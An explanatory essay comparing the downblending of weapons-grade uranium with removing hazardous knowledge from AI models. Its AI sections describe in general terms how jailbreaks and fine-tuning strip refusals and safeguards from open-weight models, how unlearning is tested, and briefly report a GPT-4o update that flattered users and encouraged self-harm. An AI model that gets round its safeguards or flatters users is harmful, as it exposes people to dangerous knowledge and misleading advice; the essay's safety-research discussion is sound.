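# Downblending Weapons-Grade Uranium and Removing Hazardous Capabilities from AI Models: How Hard Is Each to Reverse?

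## What do diluting uranium and removing a capability from a model mean?

Downblending means diluting highly enriched uranium, a material for nuclear weapons, into fuel for power reactors. Capability removal means trying to take hazardous knowledge out of an artificial intelligence (AI) model while keeping the rest of the model useful. In both cases, the question is whether people can convert something dangerous into something useful that is hard to convert back. The evidence for uranium comes from decades of industrial practice, while the measurements for AI models are only a few years old and less consistent.

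### Enriching and diluting uranium

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, and almost all the rest is the lighter uranium-235. Most reactors and all uranium weapons need a higher proportion of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. The glossary of DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, gives uranium-235's natural share as 0.711 percent and defines enrichment as any physical or chemical process that raises the proportion of a particular isotope. Because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, an enrichment plant has to use the difference in their masses, which is little more than one percent, over many stages. Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work.

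The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Highly (or High-) enriched uranium*, draws the main dividing line at 20 percent uranium-235, classing material at or above that level as highly enriched uranium (HEU) and anything below it as low-enriched uranium (LEU). The line is a convention, since a weapon becomes steadily less practical as the share of uranium-235 falls, with no abrupt change at 20 percent. Still, DFAT lists HEU as "direct-use material", meaning that it could be used in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment. Anyone who holds only LEU would still need an enrichment plant to make a weapon.

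The two main uses lie far from the line on either side. The WISE Uranium Project's *Uranium Downblending* gives about 93 percent as typical for weapons and 3 to 5 percent for commercial power reactors. Downblending mixes HEU with a much larger amount of uranium of low enrichment, called the blendstock. To reach 4 percent, the enrichment of 93 percent material has to fall by 89 percentage points, while that of natural uranium blendstock rises by only about 3.3. One tonne of HEU therefore needs about 27 tonnes of natural uranium and yields about 28 tonnes of fuel material.

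The work is ordinary chemistry. Operators bring the HEU and the blendstock into the same chemical form and then mix them, as liquids in American plants and as uranium hexafluoride gas in Russian ones. HEU can contain uranium-234, which exposes workers to radiation, and uranium-236, which absorbs neutrons and makes the fuel less effective. To dilute these isotopes further, operators often use blendstock enriched to about 1.5 percent instead of natural uranium.

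All the uranium-235 in the original tonne is still in the 28 tonnes after dilution, and it is the reason a power company will pay for them. But it is now mixed with far more uranium-238, and anyone who wanted to make a weapon would have to separate the two again.

### Weights, training and release

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. Training sets these weights. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers count this text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of data, usually to fit it to some task. It adjusts the same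 weights in much the same way.

Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights, small by current standards, on 550 billion tokens each. When they tried to teach these models hazardous subjects by fine-tuning, their longest runs used about 305 million tokens, or about 1/1,800 of the pretraining text. Somebody who wants to reverse a removal starts with a model that others have already pretrained, so the work to compare with re-enrichment is fine-tuning.

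Developers can keep a model's weights on their own computers and let customers send in questions, or they can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month at the time of the paper. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would still work.

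Most protections against misuse focus on what a model outputs. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, separate programs that screen the questions and answers. Anthropic acknowledges in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that these measures leave the model's stored knowledge unchanged. A determined user may find a jailbreak, a form of words that gets past the refusal. The protections are even easier to get around in an open-weight model, because users can skip the classifiers and fine-tune the refusals away. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model never held or has really lost.

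It is hard to tell whether a model has lost a fact or still stores it but doesn't output it, because the model fails to give the right answer in both cases. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) describes a test that Roger and Aghyad Deeb developed. They take a set of unrelated facts that the model should have lost, fine-tune the model on some of them, and check whether it improves on the others. Because the facts are independent, learning some doesn't help the model guess the rest. If accuracy on the untaught facts rises anyway, they were still in the weights.

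### A harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Removal has to be selective, erasing the forget domain (the knowledge a developer wants gone) while preserving the retain domain (the knowledge the model should keep). A successful method lowers the model's score on a test of the forget domain and holds its score steady on a test of the retain domain. Many researchers test the retain domain with MMLU, a set of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning (the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model), uses MMLU to detect unintended damage to the retain domain.

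The forget domain is harder to test, because a public examination in weapons knowledge would itself spread that knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, instead used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 questions with four possible answers each: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge, closely related to it or a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, the team removed any that a specialist flagged as sensitive, and two further experts screened every question in biology and chemistry. Lawyers then helped to assess the set against US export controls. Researchers can therefore share the test, and most of the published work on removing hazardous knowledge relies on it.

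WMDP measures less than its name suggests, because it tests only whether a model can pick out facts. Carrying out a project takes much more, and O'Brien and colleagues mention tool use and reasoning about images as well as text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may be unable to put its facts together into a sequence of steps, so a high score does not show that the model is dangerous. They consider a low score more informative, since a model without the facts probably cannot help much. That inference holds only if the model lacks the facts rather than withholding them.

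The multiple-choice format also makes scores hard to interpret. Blind guessing among four answers scores 25 percent, which researchers usually treat as showing no knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part, while their comparison model, trained on unfiltered text, scored only about 50 percent. Those two scores alone barely distinguish a model that has learned some virology from guessing by length. The researchers therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868 of the 1,273, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. Results on these stricter versions deserve more trust than results on the original.

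A later paper, *SHRED* (2026), found a mismatch between the questions and the texts that go with them. Researchers who want a model to forget a hazardous subject usually work from a supplied collection of documents, assuming the answers come from those documents. *SHRED* checked whether any long word from each correct answer appears anywhere in the collection. In biology one nearly always did, but in cybersecurity one did for fewer than half of the questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model could therefore still score fairly well on cybersecurity after a method had erased everything in the supplied texts.

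### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

Diluting uranium and removing a capability from a model can both be reversed in principle. A state with enough money and determination can enrich uranium again. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so designers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning difficult.

Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, proposed treating irreversibility as a scale rather than a yes-or-no property, ranging from steps that are easy to undo to steps that are very costly and difficult to undo. They cite North Korea's disablement of its nuclear site at Yongbyon, which aimed to delay a restart by about a year, as hardly irreversible at all. Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023), in *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, applied the scale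 to uranium. They define one measure as more irreversible than another if undoing it takes more time and more resources. By that standard, downblending a stock of HEU is more irreversible than storing it under seal, because anyone who breaks the seal gets the material back unchanged. A model that has learned to refuse is in much the same position as the sealed store, because it still has the hazardous capability.

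The degree of irreversibility, for uranium and for models alike, has four parts: what reversal costs, how long it takes, how likely others are to notice, and who is able to do it. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) cites a 2018 list of criteria from an international partnership on disarmament verification: cost, difficulty, time and the likelihood of detection. The list does not specify for whom reversal should be difficult. Cliff and colleagues had in mind a state with raw materials, industry and trained scientists, and there are few such states. Far more people can fine-tune a downloaded model. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

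Detection differs from the other obstacles to reversal because discovering an attempt to rearm does not stop it. For this reason, Cliff and colleagues insist that verification complements irreversibility and cannot replace it. Detection deters only if penalties follow, and a warning is useful only if it comes before the work is complete. A conversion that takes months to reverse is therefore worth more under inspection, because the delay gives others time to respond.

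New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* objects that the word "irreversible" is a poor fit for difficulty, time and expense, which are all matters of degree. The objection is fair as a point about English, but attempts to use a fixed threshold instead of a scale have not gone well. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, may end its monitoring of material that has become "practically irrecoverable". Mayhew and colleagues recount that the phrase was never formally defined, and that efforts around 1990 to agree on technical criteria failed because nuclear waste takes so many forms. A scale at least lets us rank measures without first agreeing on what counts as safe.

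### How far a nuclear comparison can go

Comparing downblending with capability removal is a way to organise the evidence, not an established theory, and no published author seems to have developed the comparison. The broader comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is familiar and has shaped policy proposals. António Guterres, as UN Secretary-General, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a counterpart to the US nuclear regulator.

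Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between AI and nuclear technology outweigh the similarities. They grant that both need scarce physical inputs, with nuclear technology requiring enrichment or reprocessing plants and AI requiring advanced chips. Their main objection is that nuclear controls depend on a clear distinction between peaceful and military activity, which AI lacks. The same system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. This contrast holds even though they draw the nuclear distinction somewhat too sharply, since some research reactors run on HEU.

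An operator who dilutes uranium has an enrichment level to get below and can confirm the result with an instrument, but a developer who removes a capability from a model has to judge, subject by subject, how much legitimate science to give up along with the hazardous part. Even experts can be unsure. Li and colleagues wrote 408 chemistry questions for WMDP but left chemistry out of their removal experiments because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

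## Why is diluted uranium hard to turn back into weapons material?

### Easy to mix, hard to separate

Two batches of uranium in the same liquid or gas mix completely because their atoms spread out, and the atoms do not separate again on their own. At the Russian plants that diluted uranium from old warheads, HEU gas flowed in through one pipe and blendstock through another, and reactor-grade uranium flowed out through a third. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2007*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts, describes this arrangement and calls dilution "relatively easily done".

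Chemists usually separate two substances with a reaction that affects only one of them. That works on many of uranium's contaminants, and the Russian plants used solvents to remove chemical impurities from the HEU before blending it. It does not work on isotopes. An atom's chemistry depends on its electrons, and as the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), uranium-235 and uranium-238 have the same number of them. They differ only in the nucleus, where uranium-238 has three more neutrons. However, World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* mentions a French process that exploited a tiny difference in how readily the two isotopes gain or lose electrons. It reached the pilot plant stage, but nobody put it to use.

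That leaves the small difference in mass. Every enrichment process ever operated depends on it, directly or indirectly. All the plants running today use centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards and leave the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators pass it from one machine to the next. Holdren says a plant has hundreds to thousands of them.

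### A worked dilution

The largest dilution by far took place under a 1993 agreement in which the United States bought fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian HEU. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, diluting each tonne of HEU from 90 percent uranium-235 to between 4 and 5 percent took about 30 tonnes of blendstock, which was itself 1.5 percent uranium-235.

Anyone can check these figures, because mixing neither creates nor destroys uranium-235. The HEU's loss in concentration has to balance the blendstock's gain. If *h*, *b* and *p* stand for the percentage of uranium-235 in the HEU, the blendstock and the product, each tonne of HEU needs

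(*h* − *p*) / (*p* − *b*)

tonnes of blendstock. For a product of 4.4 percent this comes to 85.6 / 2.9, or about 29.5 tonnes, which agrees with the panel's 30. The whole 500 tonnes would need about 14,750 tonnes of blendstock and yield roughly 15,000 tonnes of LEU. The HEU contributes 450 tonnes of uranium-235 to that total and the blendstock about 220.

*Megatons to Megawatts*, a page by Centrus Energy, the successor to the company that bought the fuel, gives a slightly lower total of "more than 14,000" tonnes. A slightly higher final enrichment could explain the difference. At 4.6 percent, still within the agreed range, the same calculation gives about 14,300 tonnes.

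Diluting the HEU with natural uranium would have taken less material, but it often leaves too much uranium-234 and uranium-236 in the fuel. Small amounts of uranium-234 occur in nature, and enrichment concentrates it more strongly than uranium-235 because it is lighter. Uranium-236 forms inside reactors. The WISE Uranium Project reports that HEU recovered from the reactors that made weapons material can contain as much as 25 percent uranium-236, which leaves about 1.5 percent in the diluted fuel. *HALEU* (Carlson, 2024), a paper on a newer kind of reactor fuel, notes that centrifuges can't remove uranium-236 efficiently because its mass is too close to that of uranium-235.

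A richer blendstock spreads these isotopes through more fuel. Because 1.5 percent is closer to the target enrichment than natural uranium's 0.7 percent, diluting the HEU takes more blendstock. In the WISE Uranium Project's example, each tonne of HEU needs 35.6 tonnes of 1.5 percent blendstock, compared with 27 tonnes of natural uranium. The richer blendstock is required by commercial fuel specifications, not for security. The International Panel on Fissile Materials points out that Russia could blend with natural or even depleted uranium if it used the fuel in its own reactors, where fuel need not meet Western specifications.

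Russia made its blendstock by enriching depleted uranium, the leftovers of earlier enrichment. Studies the panel cites found that the capacity to make this blendstock was the largest constraint on how fast Russia could dilute its HEU. So even in dilution, where the mixing itself was easy, separating isotopes was the slow step.

### Separative work and what dilution leaves intact

Separative work measures how much sorting an enrichment plant does. It depends on the amount of uranium processed and on the share of uranium-235 in the feed, the enriched product and the depleted leftovers, or tails. Two plants that turn the same feed into the same product and tails do the same separative work, even if one uses far more electricity. The World Nuclear Association gives about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit of separative work for gaseous diffusion, the older method, and about 50 for centrifuges. Holdren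 gives 100 to 150 for modern centrifuges, but by either figure enrichment now takes far less energy than it used to.

An operator can choose how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails. Leaving less saves uranium but takes more separative work, so any figure for separative work depends on how much is assumed to remain.

Measured by the work needed to enrich it, 5 percent reactor fuel is closer to weapons material than to natural uranium. Holdren, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, calculates that a plant has done 71 percent of the separative work for 93 percent uranium by the time it has made 5 percent fuel. The fuel's composition is still much closer to that of natural uranium, since 19 of every 20 atoms are uranium-238.

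Early enrichment takes the most effort because it involves the most material. A plant that starts with natural uranium has to process all of it to concentrate the 0.7 percent that is uranium-235. The World Nuclear Association notes that one tonne of natural uranium yields only 120 to 130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel, so most of the tonne has already gone into the tails by then. Further enrichment only has to process the small amount left, so raising the percentage much higher takes comparatively little effort.

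Carlson estimates that enriching 5 percent fuel to weapons grade takes around 16 percent of the effort needed from natural uranium, which is lower than Holdren's estimate. The two differ mostly because Carlson assumes that a plant starting from fuel leaves much more uranium-235 behind in the tails, which reduces the work but uses up more fuel. By either estimate, a state with reactor fuel and an enrichment plant has well under half of the work left to do.

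The WISE Uranium Project calculates how much of the enrichment work that went into HEU survives dilution by comparing the diluted fuel with the same amount of fuel enriched directly from natural uranium. When HEU is diluted with natural uranium, 74 percent of the original work survives as useful fuel. Mixing destroys the other 26 percent, which is roughly the amount of work an enrichment plant would have to redo to turn the fuel back into HEU.

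Dilution recovers much less of the original enrichment work when the blendstock comes from depleted uranium, because making that blendstock takes so much enrichment. In the project's standard example, only 16 percent of the work is recovered. Its more detailed analysis of what Russia did suggests that making the blendstock took 20 percent more work than the dilution could recover. This was expensive for Russia, but it did not make the fuel any harder to convert back, because re-enriching 4.4 percent uranium is the same task however much work went into the blendstock.

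### Who is stopped

The remaining work is a modest obstacle for anyone with an enrichment plant and an almost total one for anyone without one. Suppose a group steals ordinary reactor fuel. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues explain in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (2024) that uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Stealing more fuel or being skilled in chemistry wouldn't help, because the group would have to separate isotopes.

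Very few organisations can do that. Rosatom in Russia, the European company Urenco, CNNC in China and Orano in France held almost all of the world's commercial enrichment capacity in 2022, according to the World Nuclear Association. In *Banning the Production of Highly Enriched Uranium*, von Hippel (2016) counted 13 countries that used centrifuges, several of which had only small plants. Kemp and colleagues argue that this concentration effectively prevents most countries from turning fresh reactor fuel into weapons.

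Money is part of the barrier, mainly the cost of building an enrichment plant. The company now called Orano planned a $2 billion plant in Idaho but later cancelled it. That plant would have served the commercial market, so its cost is a poor estimate of what a state would spend on a small military plant. Separative work is fairly cheap for those who can buy it, with a unit selling for $92 in March 2022, down from $160 in 2010. A thief could not take advantage of these prices, because no supplier sells weapons-grade enrichment to a customer with stolen fuel.

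Dilution only delays a state that already has an enrichment plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) stresses that a country with centrifuges can use them to make either reactor fuel or weapons material. This is why inspectors watch enrichment plants so closely, and why Iran's have caused such concern. The problem is worse because a civilian plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the work needed to make weapons material.

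The head start lasts only until the fuel is used in a reactor. According to Carlson, the uranium in typical spent fuel is less than 1 percent uranium-235, little more than in natural uranium, so the reactor has used up nearly all the benefit of enrichment. But reactors also turn some uranium-238 into plutonium, and Holdren notes that a reprocessing plant can extract it for use in weapons. World Nuclear Association's *Military Warheads as a Source of Nuclear Fuel* is therefore too reassuring when it describes spent fuel as unsuitable for making weapons. Still, few countries have reprocessing plants, just as few have enrichment plants, and a state without one would have to build it.

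### Fuel just under 20 percent

The disagreement is about high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235. Nobody in this debate thinks a thief could make a weapon from 4.4 percent fuel. Research reactors have used HALEU for decades, and many designers of new power reactors now want it because it allows smaller reactors and longer periods between refuelling. Most of these designers prefer 19.75 percent, just below the legal boundary with HEU.

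In terms of separative work, HALEU is very close to weapons material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Carlson calculates that reaching weapons grade from 19.75 percent takes just over 6 percent of the effort needed from natural uranium, and about 42 percent of the effort needed from 5 percent fuel. He concedes that the reduction in effort compared with ordinary fuel looks marginal next to the total, but thinks inspectors cannot ignore it, and asks whether HALEU needs its own category between LEU and HEU.

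Carlson is mainly concerned with states that could enrich HALEU further. Kemp and colleagues make the more serious claim that HALEU enriched above about 12 percent could be used in a practical weapon without further enrichment. If they are right, a thief's lack of an enrichment plant stops being a near-total barrier at some enrichment level below 20 percent.

Kemp and colleagues' history of the 20 percent line supports their case. In 1954 the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied uranium of various enrichments for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to export research reactors. The commission concluded that fuel below 10 percent was unusable in weapons in any quantity, while fuel between 10 and 20 percent was usable if someone had enough of it. It allowed exports up to 20 percent, provided the quantities stayed too small to matter. After a second study in the 1960s, the commission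 exempted any quantity below 20 percent from its domestic security rules, and the NRC adopted the same line in 1979. The reasons for the exemption are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest two: research reactors held little HALEU, and the industry expected to run future reactors on plutonium, a far more attractive bomb material. They also cite J. Carson Mark, a former head of theoretical work at Los Alamos, who told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10 percent.

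A limit that made sense for small quantities may not suit power reactors, some of which would hold tonnes of HALEU. Kemp and colleagues want the weapons laboratories to reassess the risk and independent experts to check their work. In the meantime, they would limit power-reactor fuel to enrichments below 10 to 12 percent, or give significant quantities of richer fuel the same protection as HEU. That protection is designed to prevent theft, while the current rules for HALEU are designed to detect it early.

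The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 nuclear professionals, rejected the proposal in an open letter. It argued that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years under international inspection, with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert it. It said Kemp and colleagues had counted material as usable in weapons merely because a chain reaction was possible, and had overlooked how hard it is to build a weapon, which might be impossible with some types of fuel. It also objected to the United States changing an international standard on its own.

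The safety record is weaker evidence than the society suggests, because it comes from research reactors, where the quantities were small. The Atomic Energy Commission originally accepted 20 percent under that same condition. The objection about chain reactions also fails, because Kemp and colleagues set their limit well above the enrichment at which a chain reaction first becomes possible. But the society is right that the form of the fuel matters, and a single percentage can't account for it. The society also fairly objects that Kemp and colleagues ask for a review and then state what limit it should reach.

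Outsiders cannot settle the technical question because the best evidence is secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US weapons stockpile, has that evidence. Jill Hruby, then its administrator, took neither side in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (2025). Hruby wrote that the risk depends on the reactor type and on the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form, and that NNSA was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Maize reported in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* that the industry was resisting such a study.

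The answer matters for downblending because the United States has begun to treat HALEU as one of downblending's products. Nuclear News' *Savannah River Site could produce 3.1 MT of HALEU* (2025) describes a government plan to resume dilution at a South Carolina site, this time to make HALEU. The site had earlier made more than 300 tonnes of LEU for reactor fuel. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) lists the dilution of surplus HEU to HALEU among the agency's services to industry. Demand is part of the reason. The congressional auditor GAO warned in August 2026 that HALEU supplies might fall short in the near term.

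In 2007 the International Panel on Fissile Materials suggested that the United States pay Russia to dilute HEU quickly to 19 percent and store it until the fuel market could absorb it. Russia would then dilute it again to 4 or 5 percent. The stored uranium would be safer at 19 percent than at 90 percent. But if Kemp and colleagues are right, it would need guards against theft until the second dilution, even though it would already legally be LEU.

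## What made some uranium conversions last and others not?

Between 1995 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its nuclear weapons and sold the product as fuel for American reactors. Iran diluted, converted or exported nearly all of its enriched uranium under agreements made in 2013 and 2015, yet by 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent, higher than ever before. The two cases differed in where the uranium went afterwards and in what each government stood to gain by making more, though the physics of dilution was the same.

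### The 1993 agreement

Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the purchase in a *New York Times* article on 24 October 1991, two months before the Soviet Union broke up. Under his plan, the United States would buy Soviet weapons uranium in the form of reactor fuel. The sale would earn Moscow foreign currency and put the uranium out of reach of thieves.

In *Energy from Bombs*, Timbie (2004), who was a senior adviser at the State Department, describes what followed. American officials made a formal proposal in the summer of 1992, and the two governments signed a six-page agreement on 18 February 1993. Russia would convert 500 tonnes of HEU into LEU within 20 years, at 10 tonnes a year for the first five years and 30 tonnes a year after that. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the US government then owned, would handle the trade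 with Tenex, which the Russian atomic energy ministry controlled. The two companies agreed on a price of $82.10 per unit of separative work, or about $7.5 billion for the enrichment in all 500 tonnes.

The United States would not let USEC sign the contract until Ukraine's position was clear. Ukraine had inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads and wanted compensation for the uranium in them before it sent them to Russia for dismantling. The United States therefore advanced Russia $160 million to supply Ukraine with reactor fuel, and Russia repaid the advance out of its later deliveries. On 14 January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed a statement committing Ukraine to give up the warheads, and USEC and Tenex signed their contract the same day.

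### Disputes over payment

Most of the trouble in the following years was commercial. In 1991 American uranium producers and enrichment workers had complained that the Soviet Union was selling uranium in the United States at unfairly low prices. In June 1992 the Commerce Department responded by requiring a deposit of 116 percent of the value of any uranium imported from Russia, which in practice kept all Russian uranium out. A settlement that October let in fuel made from weapons, but only part of its value.

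Power companies usually buy their fuel in two parts, paying a mining company for natural uranium and an enrichment company to enrich it. By Timbie's figures, enrichment makes up about two-thirds of the fuel's value and natural uranium one-third. When Russian fuel arrived, USEC delivered it to a customer and was left with the natural uranium the customer had supplied for enrichment. USEC paid Russia for the enrichment, but the settlement barred Russia from selling natural uranium in the United States while the market price was below $13 a pound. The price stayed well below that, so the uranium piled up at USEC and Russia received about two-thirds of what its fuel was worth.

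Congress tried to fix this in 1996 by giving Russia ownership of the leftover uranium and a quota for selling it. The quota would rise from about 4 percent of the American market in 1998 to 37 percent in 2009. Three Western companies negotiated to buy most of the uranium, but their talks with Russia failed in 1997. The two sides reached a deal in June 1998, but it collapsed within a month, after the companies learned that USEC, which the government was about to privatise, planned to sell a large stock of its own uranium. Russia began to hold back deliveries, and by the end of 1998 they were 9 tonnes of HEU behind schedule.

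The two governments intervened with a settlement in March 1999, under which the United States paid $325 million for the natural uranium from two years of deliveries and agreed to keep 22,000 tonnes off the market for ten years. The Western companies received options to buy most of the later uranium, and Russia could take back whatever they declined. Russia used some of the uranium it took back to dilute more HEU.

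In January 2000 a Swiss company that had won an arbitration award against Russia went to court in New York and Kentucky, apparently to seize the payments and the uranium. Russia feared losing both and halted shipments that May. It resumed them after the US president issued an order protecting the payments and the uranium. The price of enrichment also caused trouble. A five-year contract raised it to about $90 a unit while market prices fell. USEC asked the government for compensation in 1999, but dropped the request after officials began interviewing companies that might replace it. From 2003 a formula tied the price to a three-year average of market prices.

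Each of these disputes could have ended the programme, but none put the delivered fuel at risk. Only the HEU still in Russia depended on continued cooperation. Deliveries recovered to 30 tonnes of HEU a year from 1999, and the fuel soon met 45 percent of American demand and generated about a tenth of the country's electricity. Russia finished converting the 500 tonnes in 2013, on schedule.

### How each side checked the other

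The United States was giving up nearly half its fuel market for security, so it needed to know that the fuel came from HEU. Russia could otherwise have enriched natural uranium to reactor grade, sold that and kept its HEU. The Russians wanted to know that the Americans used the fuel only for peaceful purposes.

American experts visited the four Russian plants that processed the uranium. According to Timbie, they watched workers cut up metal from weapons components, convert it to gas and dilute it, and they took enrichment readings with portable devices and kept copies of the accounting records. At two of the three mixing plants, instruments the Americans attached to the outside of the pipes continuously recorded the enrichment and flow of the HEU and blendstock going in and the LEU coming out. Russian monitors could visit the USEC facility that received the fuel and the five American factories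 that made it into fuel assemblies.

The pipe instruments gave strong evidence because their readings could be checked against each other. The uranium-235 in the two incoming streams had to equal the uranium-235 in the outgoing one, so a false reading on any pipe would cause a mismatch. (Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI models.) But the monitoring covered only the uranium that Russia had chosen to dilute, so the United States couldn't use it to measure how much highly enriched uranium Russia was keeping.

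### Dilution, sale and fission

At Helsinki in 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised measures to promote the irreversibility of deep nuclear cuts, including ways to prevent a rapid increase in warheads. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted irreversibility as a principle of disarmament in 2000 without defining it. A later definition by Muti, Christopher and Stott ranks measures by the time and resources needed to undo them. It is more useful here because the Russian uranium went through three changes, each harder to undo than the one before.

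Dilution alone would have been a modest obstacle for Russia. If the LEU had stayed in the country, Russia could have re-enriched it in its own plants, with most of the separative work already done.

Russia lost that head start when it sold the uranium. To regain it, Russia would have had to recover the same uranium from American companies. It could still have enriched other uranium, but it would have had to start with natural or depleted material and repeat all of the enrichment.

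Fission destroyed most of the uranium-235. More than three-quarters of it was gone when operators removed the spent fuel from the reactor, and enrichment cannot recover the destroyed atoms. The plutonium that had formed in the fuel was in the United States, where Russia could not access it.

The conversion of these 500 tonnes was about as permanent as anyone could make it, but it had much less effect on Russia's ability to make nuclear weapons. Timbie cites estimates that the Soviet Union had made between 1,000 and 1,300 tonnes of HEU for weapons, and the Russian government decided that 500 tonnes were surplus. He hoped that Russia would dilute another 500 tonnes after 2013, but no second agreement followed. The agreement also left Russia's enrichment plants in place and gave them work, since making the blendstock took about 4 million units of separative work a year. If Russia had wanted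 more warheads, it could have made them from the HEU it had kept, without re-enriching any uranium.

The definition by Muti and colleagues can therefore give two answers, depending on what a government would have to undo. It would be close to impossible for Russia to recover the particular material it gave up, but it never lost the ability to make weapons. The agreement was meant to keep surplus uranium from thieves and hostile states and to ensure that nobody used it in weapons again, so Russia's keeping that ability does not make the agreement a failure. But the agreement is weak evidence that a conversion will survive a government's attempt to reverse it, because Russia had no reason to try.

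### Iran's dilution and re-enrichment

Iran did have a reason to reverse its conversion, and it had kept the means to do so. By late 2013 it held about 200 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to nearly 20 percent. Under an interim agreement with the United States and five other powers that November, it diluted about half of this to 5 percent or less and converted the rest to an oxide, a solid suitable for research reactor fuel. The IAEA confirmed in July 2014 that Iran had finished.

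The fuller agreement of 2015 limited Iran for 15 years to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. To get below the limit, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia that December and received natural uranium in return. It kept about 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium and stored thousands more under IAEA monitoring.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored sanctions. Iran passed the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019, enriched to 20 percent in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April. It did this by enriching more uranium, without recovering any of what it had sent to Russia.

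As with the Russian sale, the material Iran exported never came back. But the export had no lasting effect on Iran's ability to replace that material, and less than three years after the American withdrawal Iran was closer to weapons-grade uranium than it had been before the talks began. Inspectors detected the change and reported each stage. This gave other governments the warning that a slow reversal is supposed to provide, but they did not agree on a response that stopped it.

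The two governments also had different incentives. The United States paid Russia for as long as it delivered fuel, but withdrew the sanctions relief that Iran had received for accepting limits. This difference may explain as much of the outcome as how the two countries disposed of their uranium.

### The remaining Iranian stock

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In its last estimate before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Five months later, the agency warned in a report that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of Iran's declared stocks, as PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium* describes. The agency's guidelines call for inspectors to verify highly enriched uranium every month.

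Dilution became part of the negotiations in early 2026. In a CBS News interview published on 27 February (*Full Transcript*), Omani foreign minister and mediator Badr Albusaidi said that Iran would stop stockpiling enriched uranium. He said the existing stock would be diluted "to the lowest level possible", that of natural uranium, and then made into fuel, "and that fuel will be irreversible". The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day.

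How hard such a dilution would be to reverse depends on the final enrichment. If Iran mixed its 440.9 kilograms with natural uranium until the product reached the old limit of 3.67 percent, it would have about 8.8 tonnes of LEU, more than 40 times the amount of uranium that the 2015 agreement allowed. That LEU would retain much of the separative work. Albusaidi's version, dilution to the natural level, would require depleted uranium, because mixing in natural uranium would always leave the product above that level. With depleted uranium of 0.3 percent, the stock would grow to about 64 tonnes and lose all its separative work, so Iran would have to enrich it again as if it were freshly mined. Turning the product into fuel would add only a chemical step, which a chemist can undo, so "irreversible" would be accurate only after a reactor had used the fuel.

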